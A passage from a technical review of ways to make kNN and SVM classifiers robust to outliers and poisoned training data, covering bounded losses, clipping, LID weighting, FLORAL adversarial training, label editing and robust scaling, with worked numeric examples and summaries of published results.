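The study measured only how well the filters detected added points, and did not train kNN, an SVM or any other classifier on the cleaned data. The attacker did not know about the filters, and the study leaves attacks designed to evade the filters to future work.

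## Versions of both classifiers built to withstand outliers

A defender can keep all the training data and change the classifier so that a few points cannot control it. For an SVM, this means limiting how much each point can affect the boundary. For kNN, it means using more neighbours, checking the labels, or measuring distance in a way that extreme values cannot distort.

### Capping the loss

A distant point has power over a linear SVM because its hinge loss never stops growing. The ramp loss, also called the truncated hinge loss, follows the hinge loss up to a chosen cap and then stays flat. With a cap of 2, it is

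min(2, max(0, 1 − y f(x)))

A point with y f(x) = −20 has a hinge loss of 21 but a ramp loss of 2. If the point moves to y f(x) = −200, its hinge loss rises to 201 but its ramp loss stays at 2. Because the ramp loss is flat in this region, a small change in the weights leaves the point's loss unchanged, so the point no longer affects the boundary.

In the twenty-point set, with C = 1 and no intercept, one positive outlier at −100 reverses an ordinary SVM. The ramp loss caps each point's loss at 2, so keeping the correct weight of 1 gives a total of 2.5 (a penalty of 0.5 plus the outlier's loss of 2), while reversing the weight gives 20.2. The attacker needs ten such outliers before reversal gives the lower total, and moving them further out does not reduce that number. If the cap is 5, four are enough.

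The ramp loss makes the SVM harder to train. The hinge loss makes the objective convex, or bowl-shaped, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one. With the ramp loss, training can stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve but that is not the best. Choosing which points to ignore also resembles the point-removal problem that Ding and colleagues proved NP-hard, so practical methods look for a good solution without guaranteeing that it is the best.

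One simple method sets aside every point whose hinge loss exceeds the cap, retrains an ordinary SVM on the rest, and repeats until the set of ignored points stops changing. The objective never rises, but the result depends on the starting weight. Suppose the method starts from the ordinary SVM's solution for the outlier at −100, a weight of −0.01. The outlier has no loss and each clean point has a loss of 1.01, which is below the cap, so the method ignores nothing and stops with every clean point misclassified. From any starting weight above 0.01, it ignores the outlier and reaches the correct weight of 1. A user can try several starting weights and keep the solution with the lowest objective, or start from an SVM trained on the most typical half of each class, as Debruyne did for the outlier map.

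Capping the loss makes little difference to points with moderate losses. A mislabelled point in the middle of the other class typically has y f(x) near −1 and a hinge loss near 2, so a cap of 2 hardly changes its effect. The backdoor point at (0, 2) has a loss of only 1 under the clean classifier. An SVM with the ramp loss gives the unused feature the same weight of 0.5 as an ordinary SVM, and the backdoor works equally well.

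### Two smooth bounded losses

The ramp loss has a sharp corner at the cap, which complicates some training methods. Du and Yang (2026), in *Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss*, use a loss that levels off smoothly. Let z = 1 − y f(x). For points that violate the margin, they start from a mixture of a linear and a squared loss,

e(z) = (p/2)z² + (1 − p)z

and convert it into

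(1/λ) [1 − 1/(1 + η e(z))]

The loss never exceeds 1/λ, and η controls how quickly it approaches that limit. With λ = η = 1 and p = 0.5, a point on the decision boundary has a loss of 0.43 and a point with y f(x) = −20 has a loss of 0.99. Correctly classified points beyond the margin also get a small loss, which is meant to make the boundary less sensitive to small errors in the features.

Training solves a series of ordinary convex problems in which each point has its own weight. After each round, a point's new weight is proportional to 1/(1 + η e(z))². With the same settings, this factor is 0.33 for a point on the boundary and about 0.00007 for the point at y f(x) = −20, so the outlier has almost no effect on the next round.

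Du and Yang also present a proof that the influence function of their linear SVM is bounded, but it overlooks points that move parallel to the boundary. The proof relies on the slope of the loss falling to zero as a point moves away, which happens when the point moves perpendicular to the boundary. When it moves parallel to the boundary, y f(x) and the slope stay the same while the point's distance from the origin grows, so with a linear kernel the influence function is unbounded even though the loss is bounded.

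The paper's first test used 150 points in two classes, centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), with a variance of 1 in each feature. Du and Yang added three outliers to the negative class (2% of the clean set), then repeated the test with three in each class (4%). The hinge-loss SVM's boundary moved visibly, while the new SVM's stayed close to the ideal. Du and Yang show this only in plots, without error rates. Each class centre is more than four standard deviations from the ideal boundary, so even a visibly tilted line might misclassify few clean points.

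For the second test, they randomly swapped 25% of the labels in 15 public data sets of 100 to 1,151 examples each. The average accuracy of a linear SVM fell from 80.5% to 78.2% with the hinge loss and from 81.5% to 80.2% with the new loss. The new loss was therefore 2 points ahead with the swapped labels, but it was already 1 point ahead on the original data. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because the search covered 1,785 combinations of settings for the new linear SVM and 17 for the standard one, and the paper describes no separate data for the final measurement.

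The cap itself seems to help a little. Under label noise, two earlier bounded losses in the same comparison each averaged 79.9%, while the four unbounded ones averaged between 78.2% and 78.5%.

A practical drawback of the new loss is that nearly every training point becomes a support vector. Du and Yang (2026), in *Sparse ε insensitive zone bounded asymmetric elastic net support vector machines*, correct this by setting the loss to zero in a band around the edge of the margin, so that points in the band have a coefficient of zero. On a partly different collection of 15 data sets, again with 25% of the labels swapped, average accuracy with a linear kernel was 81.9% with the band and 81.6% without it. Du and Yang do not report how many support vectors the band eliminated. They repeat the test on 150 points with hand-placed outliers. Both versions solve a full SVM problem in every round, which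 Du and Yang acknowledge limits their use on large data sets.

Outliers placed by hand are a weaker test than outliers chosen by an adversary. With the hinge loss, more distant outliers often do more damage, so a distant point is a reasonable substitute for a real attack. With a bounded loss, an attacker would look for points whose loss is just below the cap, because those points still affect the boundary. Neither paper searches for such points, and randomly swapping labels does not test distant points at all.

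### Limiting the features or the kernel

A defender can also keep the convex hinge loss and clip the features, replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. If the twenty-point set is clipped to the range from −2 to 2, an outlier at −21 or −1,000 moves to −2, and reversing the linear SVM without an intercept takes eleven such outliers. Clipping doesn't change clean accuracy if all the clean values lie within the limits. The limits must come from trusted data, known physical ranges or percentiles, not from the minimum and maximum of contaminated data.

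Clipping is weaker when there are many features, because an attacker can use a moderate value in each one. Debruyne's simulated outliers were shifted by 3 in each of 1,000 features, and clipping values at 3 would leave most of that shift in place. However, clipping to a trusted range would stop a backdoor that brightens a pixel that is always black in the trusted data, provided the system also clips later inputs.

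Dividing each example's feature vector by its length limits all features together but discards the length. Two emails with the same proportions of words then get identical vectors even if one email is ten times longer, which may matter for some tasks.

A bounded kernel such as the RBF kernel limits a distant point's effect without altering the data. Its main drawback is computing time, because an RBF SVM must compare each new input with every support vector, whereas a trained linear SVM needs only a single weight vector. The kernel offers no comparable protection against false labels inside a class, as the twenty-point set showed.

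### Giving suspicious points less weight

*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes an SVM that gives each training point its own value of C. The value depends on the point's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours, and the LID is 2. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the estimate is

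LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹

A point with a false label is usually far from all the points that share its label, and at a similar distance from each. If its three nearest neighbours with that label are at distances of 8, 9 and 10, its LID is about 9. A correctly labelled point might have neighbours at 1, 5 and 10, which give an LID of about 1. For each point, the method calculates one LID from points with the same label and another from points with the other label, then takes their ratio. It measures distance as 1/K − 1, where K is the RBF kernel value, because this distance can separate classes that wind around each other.

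The method turns the ratio into a weight by comparing how common that ratio is among clean points and among attacked points. The weight lies between 0.1 and 1 and multiplies C. In the twenty-point set without an intercept, a weight of 0.1 would raise the distance at which one outlier reverses a linear SVM from 20 to 200, so the attack would still work with a distant enough outlier.

The table shows test error in per cent, averaged over flip rates from 0% to 30%, when an attacker flipped the labels of the points furthest from the margin. All the SVMs used an RBF kernel. The least-squares SVM uses a squared loss that gives every training point some influence.

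| Data set | Standard SVM | LID-weighted SVM | Least-squares SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.9 | 3.1 | 16.7 |
| Acoustic | 39.2 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Ijcnn1 | 34.4 | 29.9 | 22.5 |
| Seismic | 33.2 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Splice | 31.6 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| OMNeT | 36.8 | 32.1 | 26.2 |

LID weighting helped on every data set, but it removed most of the damage only on MNIST. It worked less well at a flip rate of 30%, where clean and attacked points had similar LID values. Against points optimised with Biggio and colleagues' gradient search, it reduced the average error from 20.1% to 18.9%, while the least-squares SVM had an average error of 18.5%.

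These tests gave the defender an advantage, because the method learned from points already identified as clean or attacked. In practice, a user would have to simulate an attack or ask an expert to check a sample. The attackers also did not try to produce points with normal LID values.

### Training against false labels

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, propose a method called FLORAL, which exposes an SVM to new false labels throughout training. Each round has three steps:

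1. A simulated attacker ranks the training points by their current coefficients, which show how much each point contributes to the boundary.
2. From the top 2k points, the attacker picks k at random and flips their labels for that round.
3. The SVM takes one small step towards the best coefficients for these altered labels, then adjusts them to satisfy the usual limits.

The aim is a boundary that does not depend heavily on any small group of labels. Bal and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a stable solution and takes small enough steps, but their proof does not cover accuracy under attack.

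They tested the method on Moon, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents with 500 training points. The attacker flipped labels far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the end of training, averaged over five runs. All the methods used an RBF SVM with C = 10. "Relabelling" means neighbour votes repaired the labels before the SVM was trained.

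| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Standard SVM | LID weighting | Relabelling | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 88.1 | 94.1 |
| 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 72.1 | 69.7 |

FLORAL performed almost as well as an undefended classifier on clean data, and clearly better once the attacker flipped 15% or more of the labels. LID weighting did worse than no defence when 20% or 25% of the labels were flipped.

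The benefit was much smaller on IMDB film reviews, which RoBERTa, a language model, had converted into lists of 768 numbers. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's own classifier reached 77.2%, a standard SVM using the same kind of features reached 85.8%, and FLORAL reached 86.4%. Most of the improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from using an SVM, and adversarial training added only 0.6 percentage points.

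FLORAL needs 500 training rounds for Moon and 1,000 for IMDB. It simulates only changes to labels, so these results do not show whether it would withstand an added point far from the rest of the data.

### More neighbours or a fixed radius

For kNN, a larger k is the simplest defence against scattered false labels, isolated added points and hubs. It also produces the large vote gaps that certified accuracy depends on. The size of the smallest class limits this protection. Suppose a class has ten training points. With k = 9, an input from that class can receive at most nine votes for its class, enough to withstand four corrupted points. Beyond k = 10, each additional neighbour belongs to another class and reduces the vote gap. No choice of k can guarantee protection against more than four corrupted points, or five if the class wins ties.

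Radius voting uses more neighbours where data are plentiful. In the twenty-point set, two positive points added at −0.8 change the 3-NN prediction there. With rNN and a radius of 1, the ten negative points at −1 also vote, and the prediction stays negative by ten votes to two. But in sparse regions, an input may have only one training point within the radius, and two added points then outvote it. Other inputs have no neighbours within the radius, so the user must decide whether the classifier should return no prediction or use another rule.

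### Editing and correcting the labels

Wilson's rule removes points whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, which can make kNN more robust without increasing the k used for predictions. In the earlier example with two positive points added at −0.8, each added point's three nearest neighbours are the other added point and two negative points, so the rule with k = 3 removes both. It would keep three added points, because each would have two positive neighbours.

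In general, a tight group inside a large class survives editing if it has at least (k + 3)/2 points. Changing a unanimous prediction takes (k + 1)/2 points, so if editing uses the same k, the attacker needs only one more point. Editing with a larger k helps more. With k = 9 for editing and k = 3 for prediction, the attacker needs six points instead of the two needed without editing.

Editing requires a neighbour search for every training point and can erase small classes. Relabelling can reduce accuracy when no labels are false. On the Moon dataset, it lowered the SVM's accuracy from 96.8% to 88.1% in that case. Bal and colleagues did not test kNN on the relabelled data.

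A different correction suits label errors that are more common in one class. If p₀ and p₁ are again the shares of negative and positive labels that are wrong, kNN should predict positive when the share of positive votes exceeds

(1 + p₀ − p₁)/2

In Reeve and Kabán's example, p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 30%, so the threshold is 40% instead of 50%. Inputs where 45% of the training labels are positive are then correctly classified as positive. The user can estimate the error rates from inputs whose true class is certain. About 10% of votes should be positive among the negative inputs, and about 70% among the positive ones.

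An attacker can exploit this correction. If the user estimates p₁ from the highest share of positive votes at any point, a small cluster of points all labelled positive raises that share from 70% to 100% and lowers the estimate of p₁ to zero. The threshold becomes 55%, which is further from the correct value than the uncorrected 50%. The correction therefore works better against accidental errors than deliberate ones.

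A related correction for SVMs, which assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, performed badly in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Even when labels were flipped at random, its average error was higher than an undefended SVM's on all six data sets. On Seismic, it was 37.0%, compared with 25.5% for the undefended SVM.

### Scaling by the median and quartiles

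The defences above do not stop an outlier from distorting the scale of a feature. Robust scaling does so by replacing each value x with

(x − median)/(Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles. If an attacker adds a value of 1000 to the first feature of the twenty-point set, the quartiles are still −1 and +1. The scaled classes are 1 apart, compared with 0.002 under min-max scaling. If the irrelevant second feature is evenly spread, 3-NN still classifies the clean data correctly.

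Robust scaling also protects an SVM from the correctly labelled negative point at −21. A weight of 2 then separates the scaled classes by the full margin, compared with 22 after min-max scaling. To control a quartile, an attacker has to supply about a quarter of the whole training set, equivalent to a third of the clean set, or seven points for the twenty-point set.

Robust scaling takes little computing time, but it fails for features that are nearly always zero, such as the count of a rare word, because both quartiles are then zero and the formula divides by zero. It also leaves the outlier in the data. An outlier with a false label can still rotate a linear SVM's decision boundary, although clipping the values after scaling limits this effect.

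### Which measures suit which outliers

| Kind of outlier | Measures for kNN | Measures for SVMs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant added point with a false label | k of 3 or more is usually enough | RBF kernel, clipping, bounded loss | Strong for the RBF kernel and clipping, which limit each point's effect; weak for bounded losses, tested with hand-placed outliers |
| Distant point that distorts scaling | Robust scaling, range checks | Robust scaling, range checks | Strong in principle, but without tests against an attacker |
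| Scattered false labels | Larger k, editing | Bounded loss | Strong for a larger k, with theorems and experiments; modest for bounded losses, with gains of one or two points |
| Compact group of false labels | Larger k, radius voting where data are dense | Linear kernel | Strong for voting while the group is small enough; weak for SVMs |
| Relabelled extreme points | Larger k | FLORAL, LID weighting | Moderate for a larger k; mixed for the SVM methods, whose attackers did not adapt to them |
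| More label errors in one class | Corrected vote threshold | None with good support | Strong for random errors at fixed rates; weak for labels an attacker chooses |
| Planted hub | Larger k | Not applicable | Weak, based on the limit of one vote per point |
| Backdoor along an unused feature | Not tested | Clipping to a trusted range | Weak, based on reasoning alone |
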